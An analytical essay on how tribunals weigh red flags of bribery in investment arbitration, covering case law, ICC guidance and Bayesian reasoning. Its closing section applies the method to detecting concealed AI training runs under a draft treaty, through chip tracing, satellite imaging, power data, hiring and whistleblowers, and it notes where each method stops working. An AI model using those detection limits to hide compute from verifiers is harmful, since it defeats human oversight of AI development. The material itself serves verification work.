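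ICC insists that a tribunal must not simply count flags, because an honest deal can have many and a corrupt deal can have none. Some flags also overlap. Oil and mining have a reputation for corruption partly because of the countries where the deposits are, so a tribunal that counts both the industry and the country may be counting one fact twice. ICC adds that general flags, however many, cannot support a finding of corruption without specific ones.

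### The cases side by side

The table lists the main investment cases. *Metal-Tech* has two rows because the tribunal reached different conclusions about different recipients. The Laos row covers only the alleged bribe to stop the audit.

| Case | Direct evidence or admission | Specific flags | Explanation offered | Standard applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *World Duty Free* (2006) | The payer described the payment | Cash, secrecy, go-between close to the president | Customary gift or public donation; rejected | None chosen, as the evidence met any | Proved |
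| *EDF* (2009) | Contested testimony; recording excluded | Few, as no money moved | The official gave a different account | Clear and convincing evidence | Not proved |
| *Metal-Tech* (2013), Chijenok and Sultanov | Payments admitted, but not their purpose | Large fees, no proven work, offshore companies, ties to government | Lobbying and advice; rejected | Reasonable certainty | Proved |
| *Metal-Tech* (2013), Ibragimov | Payments admitted, but not their purpose | Large fee, vague contract, foreign companies | Negotiation and management; partly documented | Reasonable certainty | Not proved |
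| *Croatia v. MOL* (2016) | Alleged go-between testified; disbelieved | Unexplained payments and consultancy agreements | Pipeline lobbying; not ruled out | Reasonable certainty, though it also failed on the balance of probabilities | Not proved |
| *Union Fenosa* (2018) | None | Generous pay, access to the minister, no tender | The partner's idea and expertise; rejected | Balance of probabilities | Not proved, with one dissent |
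| *Lao Holdings* and *Sanum* (2019), audit | Cash to a go-between admitted | Timing, cash, no loan agreement | Loan to a friend; rejected | Above the balance of probabilities, below the criminal standard | Probable, but not proved |
| *Worley* (2023) | Emails and expense records of favours to officials | False descriptions, contracts without tender | Team-building and meetings; rejected | Corrupt purpose inferred from the circumstances | Proved |

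In the three proved cases, the accusers could show that an official, or someone close to one, had received something. Kenya's president received cash, Petroecuador's officials received trips and dinners, and Metal-Tech paid the prime minister's brother and a man in the president's office. In the failed cases, investors made large, suspicious payments to intermediaries (Union Fenosa's local partner, the go-between in Laos and Ibragimov), but the accusers could not show that an official, or anyone close to one, had received anything.

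The recipient's connection to the disputed decision also seems to matter, as contrasting *Worley* with *Union Fenosa* and *Vladislav Kim* suggested. *World Duty Free* fits this pattern because Moi approved the project himself. The Laos cases also fit, because the state never named the official who stopped the audit.

A failed explanation seems to have done the most damage when no plausible innocent one remained, which is why it hurt Worley more than Union Fenosa. Lobbying was a possible explanation in both *Metal-Tech* and *Union Fenosa*, but the tribunals treated it very differently. The ICSID tribunal in *Metal-Tech* reasoned that lawful lobbyists would have worked openly, without secret contracts and payments through offshore companies. It added that none of the three consultants was qualified to lobby and that Uzbek law did not recognise lobbyists. Union Fenosa's partner had worked openly,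 and the tribunal's majority counted this in the company's favour.

The standard of proof does not consistently explain the results either. Egypt failed to prove corruption on the ordinary standard, while Uzbekistan succeeded on one that sounds stricter. The choice of standard clearly changed the finding only in the Laos cases. ICC describes the *Lao Holdings* test as lower than "clear and convincing", but the paragraph it quotes says only that the test is lower than the criminal standard.

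### Where the pattern breaks

Neither *Metal-Tech* finding fully fits the pattern. Chijenok worked on personnel matters and had no power to approve the plant. Sultanov's brother had power over the project, but nobody traced any money to him. If the tribunal had required a benefit traced to someone with power over the decision, Uzbekistan would have lost.

The Laos cases also don't fit neatly. The arbitrators thought bribery more likely than not, though they didn't know who had taken the money. Under a balance-of-probabilities standard, bribery would have been proved without tracing a payment to an official. French judges went further in *Sorelec* and annulled awards for corruption, although nobody had traced a payment to the Libyan minister.

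Three cases with a finding of corruption and a handful without one cannot establish what leads a tribunal to find corruption. The possible causes also tend to occur together. Ecuador had revealing emails, named recipients, convicted officials and an investor with poor explanations, so it is unclear which of these were necessary. The cases are not fully independent either, since two arbitrators sat on both Laos tribunals and one of them, Brigitte Stern, also sat in *Worley*. The cases differ in many other ways, including who made the accusation and how much the investor's witnesses were willing to say.

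Awards are also imperfect data, because arbitrators write their reasons after they have decided and emphasise the facts that support the result. The *Metal-Tech* tribunal stressed the consultants' lack of qualifications, while the *Union Fenosa* majority accepted that the consultant in that case lacked relevant experience but did not dwell on it. The difference may reflect how suspicious each tribunal had already become.

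The pattern also does not show which investors paid bribes. Croatian criminal courts convicted the former prime minister over the bribe that arbitrators found unproved in the *MOL* cases. A careful briber leaves no traceable benefit to an official, so some of the failed allegations may have been true.

### Should enough flags create a presumption?

The Moscow arbitration lawyer Vladimir Khvalei argues that the usual rules make hidden bribery almost impossible to prove, even when the standard is only the balance of probabilities. He would let a tribunal presume bribery once enough red flags are present, and then require the other side to prove that the contract was legitimate.

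His argument rests on what the two sides to a bribe need from each other. Suppose a builder promises a minister 10% of a $100 million contract. The minister wants to be sure of payment after awarding the contract, and the builder does not want to pay if it loses. They cannot write this down, so they replace the minister with a trusted intermediary and call the bribe "consultancy". The intermediary's contract will probably still promise a percentage, payable only if the builder wins, for services that leave nothing to inspect. On this view, these flags result from the terms of the original bargain, which is a good reason to take them seriously.

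However, honest success-fee contracts have many of the same terms, because a client also wants to pay an honest agent only for results. Khvalei answers that a genuine consultant can easily rebut the presumption with staff records, reports, details of past projects or evidence of market rates. An engineering firm often can, but this is harder for someone who makes introductions by telephone, or for any business after 15 years.

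ICC rejects presumptions based on red flags alone. It argues that secrecy cannot justify weaker proof, because the transactions usually look valid and a finding of corruption has severe consequences. It also refuses to shift the burden of proof merely because an accuser has assembled a preliminary case made mostly of flags. Khvalei is one of three co-chairs of the ICC task force that produced the document, although other members led the work on red flags, so even specialists who want arbitrators to take corruption seriously disagree on this.

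Khvalei's proposal is easier to defend in the disputes he mainly has in mind, where a consultant sues for an unpaid fee. The consultant already has to show that the fee is due, should know what work was done, and can lose only that fee. An investor may have to answer for a consultant who left years ago, and could lose compensation for an entire factory. ICC has the better argument in investment cases, where a presumption could lead a tribunal to find bribery based on a few common contract terms and a lost file.

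Khvalei also wants arbitrators to rely on their "inner conviction" instead of the usual standards of proof. He reasons that weighing the parties' evidence against each other makes sense when each party supplies its own, but not when the tribunal investigates for itself, since nobody can say which side its discoveries belong to. This is not very convincing, because a missing report makes bribery more likely whether the state or the tribunal noticed the gap. He also goes too far in claiming that the ordinary standard makes proof impossible, since the Laos tribunals thought the evidence of bribery met it.

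### A duty to explain

A middle course is to leave the burden of proof with the accuser but require the other party to explain facts that only it can know. Suppose again that a mining company paid a consultant $2 million just before a minister signed its licence. The state must still prove the bribe, but once it has shown the payment and the apparent lack of any work, the company has to say what the consultant did and produce whatever records it should have.

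If the company produces credible reports, the state needs other evidence. If it produces nothing, the tribunal may draw an adverse inference that the consultant did no legitimate work, but that does not prove a bribe. The money might have been a favour to a friend or stolen by the company's manager. The tribunal has to weigh the inference with the other evidence, such as the consultant's relationship with the minister.

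If the company has only a duty to explain, the state loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas under a reversed burden the company would lose. ICC blurs this difference. It says that the burden stays with the accuser, but also that a party may bear the burden of proving that services existed, and that it "matters little" whether lawyers call this shifting or reversing.

According to Wolters Kluwer, Khvalei told the 2025 panel about a consultant who claimed $2 million for preparing "technical technological documentation". The client agreed that it had received the documents but refused to pay. When the arbitrator asked for a copy, neither side could produce one, and it seemed that the documents might never have existed. Khvalei advised arbitrators who notice red flags to ask for documents, which is much milder than presuming guilt and works even when neither party wants to mention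 corruption.

A party's duty to explain has to depend on what it can reasonably be expected to know. An investor should know why it hired a consultant, but may be unable to find out what he did with his fee. ICC accepts that the passage of time or a change in a company's ownership can excuse missing records, and that data protection or state secrecy laws can sometimes prevent disclosure. Tribunals should still examine such excuses carefully.

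The same duty should apply to an accuser that fails to look for evidence it controls. Laos, for example, never asked who had stopped the audit.

### Is a validated flag already evidence?

ICC says that a red flag initially suggests only a possibility of corruption. Once validated, it makes elements of the offence "probable", but it has "yet to acquire probative force". It acquires that force only after the tribunal considers it together with everything else under the rules of evidence.

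Taken literally, this is incoherent. Evidence has probative force if it makes a disputed fact more or less likely, so a flag that makes bribery more likely has some. ICC seems to accept this elsewhere, where it says that a strong flag, such as a high fee with no proof of services, can have "a strong probative value".

ICC may mean that calling a fact a red flag doesn't make it more suspicious. That is correct, since an unqualified consultant is equally suspicious whether or not the fact appears on a compliance officer's list. ICC may also mean that one flag is hardly ever enough for a finding. That is correct too, but a single flag is still evidence.

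Some red flags on the standard lists prove nothing in a particular case. For example, a confidentiality clause is not evidence of corruption in an industry where honest companies use such clauses as often as corrupt ones do. ICC's definition of validation, the second step, includes checking a flag's relevance and strength, so a clause like this should not pass.

The mistake could affect results because, under ICC, a flag may fail validation for being "inconclusive or limited in nature". Most circumstantial evidence is inconclusive on its own, so a tribunal that discards every inconclusive flag at the second step may have little left to combine at the third. The Versailles court's sign-by-sign approach in Alstom's case carried the same risk. The majority in *Union Fenosa* said that "even the reddest of red flags" is not enough without proof of corruption. This is hard to reconcile with its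 own view that circumstantial evidence can be as good as direct evidence, because the flags might be the proof.

ICC also says that in circumstantial reasoning, the facts together make a finding of corruption "inevitable". This is a much higher standard than the balance of probabilities, although ICC assumes that a civil standard applies.

ICC also suggests that the right standard of proof may depend partly on how many validated flags there are and how specific they are. This confuses the strength of the evidence with the level of confidence it has to produce, as in the debate over *EDF*.

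ICC's checks are useful even without the claim that red flags lack probative force. A tribunal should still ask whether each fact is true, whether honest deals often have the same feature, and whether two flags describe the same thing. A weak flag would then carry a little weight at the third step instead of none.

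## How much several red flags prove together

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a red flag adds to the case for bribery, even when the flag is weak and adds only a little. Arbitrators do not calculate this way, and some avoid even naming a standard of proof. The tribunal in *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2007), which Duggal quotes, declined to resolve "the current uncertainty about the standard of proof". The rule is still a good check on arbitrators' reasoning, because it explains why five flags can make bribery almost certain in one case and prove very little in another. The numbers in the bribery examples are illustrative.

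### From one flag to five

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out the rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, in terms of odds. A 10% probability of bribery is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because there is one corrupt deal for every nine honest ones. The base rate, which is how common bribery is among comparable deals, gives the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone considers the flags. Each flag has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears in corrupt deals than in honest ones. If 60% of corrupt deals involve an unqualified consultant and only 20% of honest deals do, the ratio is 3. To get the posterior odds, multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of every flag. With B for bribery and E for the evidence, the formula is:

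P(B | E) / P(not B | E) = [P(B) / P(not B)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | not B)]

P(E | B) means the probability of seeing the evidence if there was bribery, and the last bracket is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 10% of comparable mining licences involve bribery, and that the state proves five red flags, each three times as common in corrupt deals as in honest ones. The odds of bribery start at 1 to 9. One flag alone would raise them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, and the state would lose. All five flags multiply the starting odds by 3 five times, giving 243 to 9, a probability of about 96%. This is the best argument for weighing flags together, which the Versailles court failed to do in Alstom's case.

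### Flags that repeat each other

That calculation works only if the flags are independent, meaning that one flag does not make another more likely, either among honest deals or among corrupt ones. Real flags are often not independent. An honest consultant who uses an offshore company for tax reasons will probably also have a foreign bank account, a foreign address and owners who appear on no public register. A state can list these as four flags, even though they mostly result from the decision to use an offshore company.

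The tribunal should therefore consider only deals that already have the earlier flags, and ask how much more often the next flag appears in the corrupt ones than in the honest ones. If the last four flags largely repeat the first, each might have a ratio of only 1.2. The combined ratio is then 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 6.2. The odds of corruption are 6.2 to 9, a probability of about 41%, so the state now loses even on the balance of probabilities. Some of the flags in *Metal-Tech* overlapped in this way.

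Prosecutors made this mistake in a California robbery case. In 1964, they charged Janet and Malcolm Collins in Los Angeles because the couple matched a description of the robbers. A mathematician multiplied assumed frequencies for a beard, a moustache, blond hair, a ponytail, an interracial couple and a yellow convertible, and got a 1 in 12 million chance that a couple would have all of these features. The jury convicted. California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1968, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too. The frequencies also had no reliable source.

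In Britain, a paediatrician testified against Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. He put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But a genetic or environmental cause of the first death could make a second more likely. A court eventually overturned her murder conviction.

### The base rate

If bribery taints only 1% of comparable licences, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the same flags prove much less:

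| Base rate | Five independent flags | One flag and four that largely repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 41% |
| 1% | 71% | 6% |

People who ignore the base rate tend to overestimate the strength of the evidence. Suppose 1% of contracts are corrupt, and every corrupt contract has a very large fee, but only 5% of honest ones do. The odds that a contract with such a fee is corrupt are then 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. Someone who puts the probability at 95% has confused the chance that an honest contract has a very large fee with the chance that a contract with such a fee is honest. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy.

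The Clark case also shows why an unlikely innocent explanation does not prove guilt. Two natural deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders by a mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly estimates the probability of the murders at 1 in 100 million, which would make natural deaths slightly more probable. That estimate relies on the same doubtful assumption of independence. An arbitrator who finds an investor's story far-fetched should likewise ask how probable the state's story is.

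Tribunals have no reliable base rate for bribery, and it is not obvious which deals they should use to estimate one. A tribunal could look at all mining licences in the country, only those whose holders hired a local consultant, or only those that ended in arbitration. An American court faced this problem when it had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on earlier trips. The prosecution's expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on a New York bridge, and data on toll collectors would have given a very different answer. Smugglers were easily the better comparison, but it might not be easy to choose between two groups of mining companies.

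Using base rates may also be unfair, because an honest company in a country with widespread bribery would lose on weaker evidence than one elsewhere. If a tribunal uses the country's record to set the base rate, it must not count the country's reputation again as a red flag.

Trying a range of base rates can limit these problems. Five independent flags make bribery more likely than not at any base rate above about 0.4%, so the exact rate hardly matters. The overlapping flags do so only above about 14%, so a tribunal that relied on them would depend heavily on the base rate it assumed for the country.

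### Green flags and missing documents

A green flag has a likelihood ratio below 1. If 60% of honest companies ran a real background check on their consultant and only 20% of corrupt ones did, the ratio is one third. Proof of such a check would lower the 96% to 90%, and the 41% to 19%. A neutral fact, like the "black flags" in *Union Fenosa*, has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

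Exculpatory evidence can have a much larger effect. In Norman Fenton and Martin Neil's probability model of the Clark case, the evidence at trial, including signs of bruising, raised the probability of guilt from about 8% to 70%. Later evidence that the first child had been ill cut it to less than 0.5%.

The absence of a red flag is evidence against corruption, though an accuser is unlikely to mention it. If a flag appears in 60% of corrupt deals and 20% of honest ones, it is missing from 40% of corrupt deals and 80% of honest ones, so its absence halves the odds of corruption. Suppose the tribunal checks ten independent flags of this strength and finds only five. The probability of bribery is then 46%, whereas counting only the five flags it found would give 96%.

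A company's failure to produce documents can be weighed in the same way. Say the probability of bribery is 41% when the tribunal asks for the consultant's reports, and the company has none. Assume that 90% of consultants who merely pass on bribes leave no reports. If this consultant was an engineer who worked on the mine two years ago, perhaps only 5% of honest ones would have left none either. The ratio of 90% to 5% is 18, which raises the probability to about 93%. If he made introductions by telephone 15 years ago, perhaps 80% of honest consultants would have left nothing. The ratio is then about 1.1, which raises the probability only to 44%. Missing documents are therefore strong evidence only if an innocent party would probably have had them. Even then, the tribunal must not count the missing reports in full if "no visible work" is already one of its flags.

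Gaps in the accuser's evidence also matter. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a court should decide a case only when it has the evidence a conscientious investigation would be expected to produce. Laos fell short of this standard because it did not ask who had stopped the audit.

### Proving every element

More flags can make a single fact more probable, but each additional fact an accuser has to prove lowers the probability that all of them are true. Suppose the state must show that the consultant paid the minister and that the minister granted the licence in return. If each fact is 70% likely and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. With a third independent fact at 70%, it falls to 34%.

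The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this as an objection to probabilistic accounts of proof in 1977. Common law courts arguably treat a case as proved once the claimant has proved each element, yet on these figures the whole case is probably false. A good reply is to assess the whole allegation on all the evidence rather than score each part separately. The elements of bribery are also rarely independent. If the minister took the consultant's money, he very probably gave something in return. If that is 90% likely, the chance of both is 63%, and the state wins on the balance of probabilities. But the whole allegation can never be more probable than its weakest element, which was the problem with the intermediate standard in the Laos cases.

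The tribunal also has to know which element of bribery a flag supports. Forensic scientists draw a similar distinction. A DNA match may show who left a trace at a crime scene, but not whether that person committed the crime. Five flags about a consultancy contract might make it 96% likely that the contract was a sham, but the company's manager could have used it to steal the money rather than to pay a bribe. The likelihood ratio depends on which alternative the tribunal compares with bribery. Payment for no work is far more common in bribery than in honest consultancy, but perhaps no more common in bribery than in theft. A tie to the minister would help to distinguish bribery from theft.

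### How probable is probable enough?

Decision theory offers a way to set the standard of proof. Let p be the probability of bribery, C1 the cost of wrongly finding it, and C2 the cost of missing it. A tribunal that finds bribery will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it rejects the allegation, the expected cost is p × C2. It should therefore find bribery when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

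p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrong finding and a missed bribe are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the balance of probabilities. If a wrong finding is three times as bad, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. This is at the lower end of the 75–80% that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests for clear and convincing evidence. The investor with five independent flags and a base rate of 10% would lose under either threshold. With a base rate of 1%, the probability of corruption would be 71%, enough for a finding under the 50% threshold but not the 75% one.

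Applied to the dispute over *EDF*, the formula implies that an arbitrator who wants to be 90% sure must consider a wrongful finding of corruption nine times as bad as a missed bribe, and should be able to justify that ratio. The formula also explains why a compliance officer can reasonably act on flags that would not satisfy a tribunal. If hiring a corrupt consultant is nine times as bad as turning away an honest one, the officer should refuse anyone whose probability of corruption exceeds 10%.

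The derivation leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, and scholars disagree about whether the threshold should vary from case to case. If the probabilities are sound, fewer than a quarter of findings under a 75% threshold should be wrong, because many cases will be well above the threshold.

### Objections to numbers

The ratios are guesses, since nobody has measured how often, for example, honest mining companies hire a minister's cousin. A guess of 3 can look like a measurement once it is in a formula. The American scholar Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that formulas would also lead jurors to see their own role as "largely mechanical and automatic". Defenders of the formulas reply that an arbitrator who says a fact "strongly suggests" bribery is guessing too, but less openly. That is a fair defence of using the numbers to test an argument, but not of putting 71% in an award.

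A deeper objection is that a high probability does not always seem to be enough for proof. Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator picked at random probably did not pay, but it would be odd to let the organisers win a lawsuit against that person on this basis alone. Ross (2024) uses this "proof paradox" to ask whether proof is simply about probability. In investment arbitration, if companies had obtained 60% of a country's mining licences by bribery, a tribunal relying on that figure alone would rule against every mining company there, including the honest ones.

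Some philosophers answer that such thin evidence is itself suspicious, because a serious accuser would normally have found more. Christian Dahlman points out that verdicts based on such evidence give nobody a reason to obey the law, since they do not distinguish lawful from unlawful behaviour. This matters especially for bribery, because deterrence is one of the main reasons for dismissing a corrupt investor's claim. Dahlman's point also gives tribunals a reason to rely less on general flags, such as a country's reputation, which the ICC describes as weaker indicators than specific ones.

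### Comparing whole explanations

Many scholars think that courts should compare stories instead of calculating probabilities. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors build accounts of what happened and choose the one that best fits the evidence and is the most coherent and complete. Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that the version that best explains the evidence should win. On this approach, the tribunal would ask whether bribery or honest consultancy better explains the fee, the offshore company, the missing reports and the date of the licence, taken together.

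This is much closer to what arbitrators do. The *MOL* tribunal listed the implausible parts of one witness's story, and the arbitrators in *Union Fenosa* disagreed about whether lobbying or corruption better explained the local partner's pay. It also makes double counting less likely, because one innocent fact, such as a consultant's tax arrangements, can explain several flags.

But the best explanation may still be more likely false than true. If the two elements are independent and each 70% likely, the chance that both are true is 49%, that only the first is true 21%, that only the second is true 21%, and that neither is true 9%. Bribery, which requires both, is easily the most likely of the four explanations, but there is a 51% chance that one of the others is true. Edward Cheng would let the accuser win here, because he compares the accusation with each alternative separately. Rafal Urbaniak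 objects that the defence needs only the accusation to be false, which is more likely than not. Urbaniak has the better argument if the standard is the balance of probabilities.

The result can also depend on who is allowed to propose an explanation. If the *Union Fenosa* tribunal had compared only the parties' explanations, without the majority's theory of lawful lobbying, Egypt might have won. But a tribunal has good reason to consider explanations that neither party offers, because an explanation can be true even if neither party wants to admit it.

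### Do red flags predict corruption?

To measure a flag's likelihood ratio, researchers need data on honest deals as well as corrupt ones. A list drawn only from known scandals shows how often the flag appears in corrupt deals, but not how often it appears in honest ones. Some of the few real tests come from public procurement.

Kenny and Musatova (2009), in *‘Red Flags of Corruption’ in World Bank Projects*, looked for 13 common flags in the records of a sample of water and sanitation projects, two of which had been publicly linked with corruption allegations. Almost every contract had at least one flag, and the potentially tainted contracts did not have notably more than the others. This suggests that simply counting flags is of little use, though the sample was small and some of the other contracts may have been corrupt too.

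*Corruption red flags in public procurement* (Decarolis and Giorgiantonio, 2022) is a much larger study, covering 12,786 Italian roadwork contracts from 2009 to 2015. Firms with a conviction had won only about 2% of the contracts, so proven corruption was too rare to use as the outcome. The researchers instead recorded whether police had ever investigated an owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption or a related crime, which was true of 15% of contracts. An investigation does not prove guilt, and it may have been unrelated to the contract.

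A standard regression performed poorly when it used the flags available to Italy's anti-corruption authority, together with the year, region and price range. About 77% of the contracts it marked as risky had gone to firms with no such investigation, and it missed 69% of the contracts won by investigated firms. These rates are only a rough guide, because the paper's error counts imply that investigated firms had won about 25% of the contracts, not 15%.

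A more flexible method called a random forest seemed to do far better. On the same contracts, 88% of those it marked had gone to investigated firms, although it missed more than half of the contracts that such firms had won. On a smaller set with more flags, every contract it marked had gone to an investigated firm, and it missed only 9% of the contracts those firms had won. These figures do not show how well the method would work on new contracts because, as Decarolis and Giorgiantonio note, random forests tend to closely fit the data used to build them.

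Some well-known flags were less common in contracts won by investigated firms. Contracts that officials had rushed through as "urgent", for example, were slightly less likely to go to those firms. The researchers suggest that corrupt officials avoid methods they know the authorities are watching. If so, a flag can lose its value once it is published.

The study also shows how a red flag taken from a real scandal can mislead. In a case near Naples, bidders had to visit the worksite, and an official used the visits to identify them and passed their names to a Camorra clan, which could then pressure them to withdraw. But about half of the Italian tenders with data on this point required a site visit, and the regression showed no clear link between that requirement and investigated firms.

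Neither study tested the flags that matter most in investment arbitration, such as a consultant who has no work to show or is related to a minister, and those may well be stronger. Still, a ratio of 3 for every flag could be too high. Five independent flags with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise a base rate of 10% only to about 22%. That may justify an investigation, but it is far too low to support a finding of bribery.

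## Could red flags establish a concealed AI training run?

A secret training run, unlike a bribe, needs a lot of equipment, which somebody has to buy, house, power and cool. This gives an investigator more to look for than a tribunal usually has. But chips and electricity have many lawful uses, so the investigator still has to infer what the equipment was for, much as the *Metal-Tech* tribunal had to infer what the consultants' fees were for.

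### What an agreement would forbid

In a training run, computers process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers in an AI model to improve its output. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A chip can do only so many operations a second, so a large run needs many chips, a long time, or both. The chips also use a lot of power and turn it into heat. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP (a one followed by 27 zeros) would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to finish within two years. They would draw 32 megawatts (MW), as much as 26,000 American homes.

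*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a detailed draft treaty published by MIRI, a research organisation that wants to prevent the creation of superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. States would also have to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility.

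This limit is far below the compute developers already use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that they had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes other proposals that would ban only runs above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

No such agreement is in force. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), their presidents agreed in November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. Neither step limits training. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues republished their draft in July 2026, they said that the political will for it did not yet exist.

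### Missing chips and visible cooling

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is still about 50 times as many as Parshall's run of 10^27 FLOP would need.

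A million untraced chips make a hidden cluster possible but do not implicate anyone in particular. They are like a country's reputation for corruption, which the ICC treats as a general flag. A specific flag would be a sales record showing that a company had bought 20,000 chips when its declared facilities held only 12,000. Even when the owner is known, the chips may be hard to locate. Epoch AI has identified facilities housing only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large, visible facilities.

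Cooling equipment makes large data centres easier to find. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and typically needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment would look out of place. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

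Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. The figure is based on one open study, in which image-recognition software found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to locate the threshold precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better. But smaller facilities do look less distinctive. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 nothing on the outside is distinctive. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder at any size, so Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

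### Steady electricity use

Electricity records might reveal sites that satellites miss. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about the same as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day, so a steady load stands out.

Parshall measures how steady a building's power use is by dividing its average load by its peak load. The result is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a site whose load barely varies. Among buildings that average more than 50 kW, the ratio exceeded 0.9 in a typical month for 0.8% of a set of real buildings (6 of 796), but for only 0.002% of those in a computer model of the national building stock.

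These percentages are false-alarm rates, the share of ordinary buildings that would look like hidden sites. Suppose that investigators screen 400,000 buildings, that 100 of them hide a site, and that the screen catches all 100. At a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, the screen also flags about 3,200 ordinary buildings, so only about 3% of the flagged buildings hide a site. At 0.002%, it flags about eight ordinary buildings, and about 93% of the flagged buildings hide a site.

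| False-alarm rate | Innocent buildings flagged | Guilty share if 100 hide a site | Guilty share if 10 hide a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | About 3,200 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 0.002% | About 8 | 93% | 56% |

The same flag is therefore either weak evidence or close to proof, depending on which rate is right. The real buildings were not a representative sample. The model is meant to be representative, but it simulates electricity use and may leave out unusual buildings. Neither rate covers buildings averaging less than 50 kW, a group that would include a 16-chip site.

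Investigators could at least measure the true share of buildings with steady electricity use with help from utilities, because about 85% of commercial electricity meters in the United States are smart meters that record use every hour or every 15 minutes. Nobody has comparable data for most signs of bribery. Investigators would have to fix the test in advance, though. About 4% of the real buildings scored above 0.9 in at least one month of the year, so anyone free to pick the month would get five times as many false alarms.

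Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20–40 kW. The local utility cut the theft by more than 80% with smart meters and other monitoring. Parshall's results assume that investigators can trust the measurements. This is reasonable when a utility is looking for thieves or a government is looking for a company that is hiding from it, but a government running the secret project itself may also control the electricity data.

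### Records, hiring and whistleblowers

Building permits, sales records and company documents can connect chips to a particular owner, place and date. An invoice for 5,000 AI chips is much better evidence of a cluster than a steady electricity bill. A permit for a large electrical substation is also weaker evidence than the invoice, because a factory needs one too. Smaller sites leave fewer records.

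Hiring is better evidence of purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Their draft would let inspectors interview people who had worked on restricted research and track where they work. If 30 of them joined a logistics company within a few months, inspectors would have good reason to ask why. The explanation might be innocent, since the draft would still allow AI research for specific tasks such as drug discovery and robotics.

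Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the people who would know about an undeclared cluster, including construction workers, suppliers, finance staff and researchers. A whistleblower who worked on the run can give direct evidence, as Ali did about his payment in *World Duty Free*. But a supplier may know only that the chips arrived, and an engineer may not know how large the whole run was.

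Whistleblowers can also lie. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them asylum and money, which would encourage honest reports but also give people a reason to make false ones. For similar reasons, tribunals distrusted the witness in *Metal-Tech* who hoped for a shorter sentence and the supposed go-between in *MOL*. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the allegation.

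### From chips to a forbidden run

An investigator might want to show that chips are at a site, that someone used them for training, or that a single run crossed the forbidden threshold. Most indicators help show only that chips are present.

| Indicator | Are chips there? | Did someone use them for training? | Did a run cross the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with no known owner | Possible, but no location | No evidence | Shows only that enough chips may exist |
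| Steady power use | Some support | No evidence from ordinary billing data | Helps to estimate capacity |
| Cooling visible from above | Strong support for a large data centre | No evidence | Helps to estimate capacity |
| Construction and purchasing records | Strong support if they list chips | Little evidence | Can show the number of chips and the start date |
| Hiring | Little evidence | Some support | No evidence |
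| Whistleblower | Direct evidence from someone who saw them | Direct evidence from someone who worked on the run | Direct evidence only from someone who knows the run's size |

Adding up the indicators in the first column does not prove training. A single lawful data centre that only runs finished models for customers could have steady power use, cooling towers and a new substation, so these indicators overlap as the offshore company and foreign bank account do in the bribery example.

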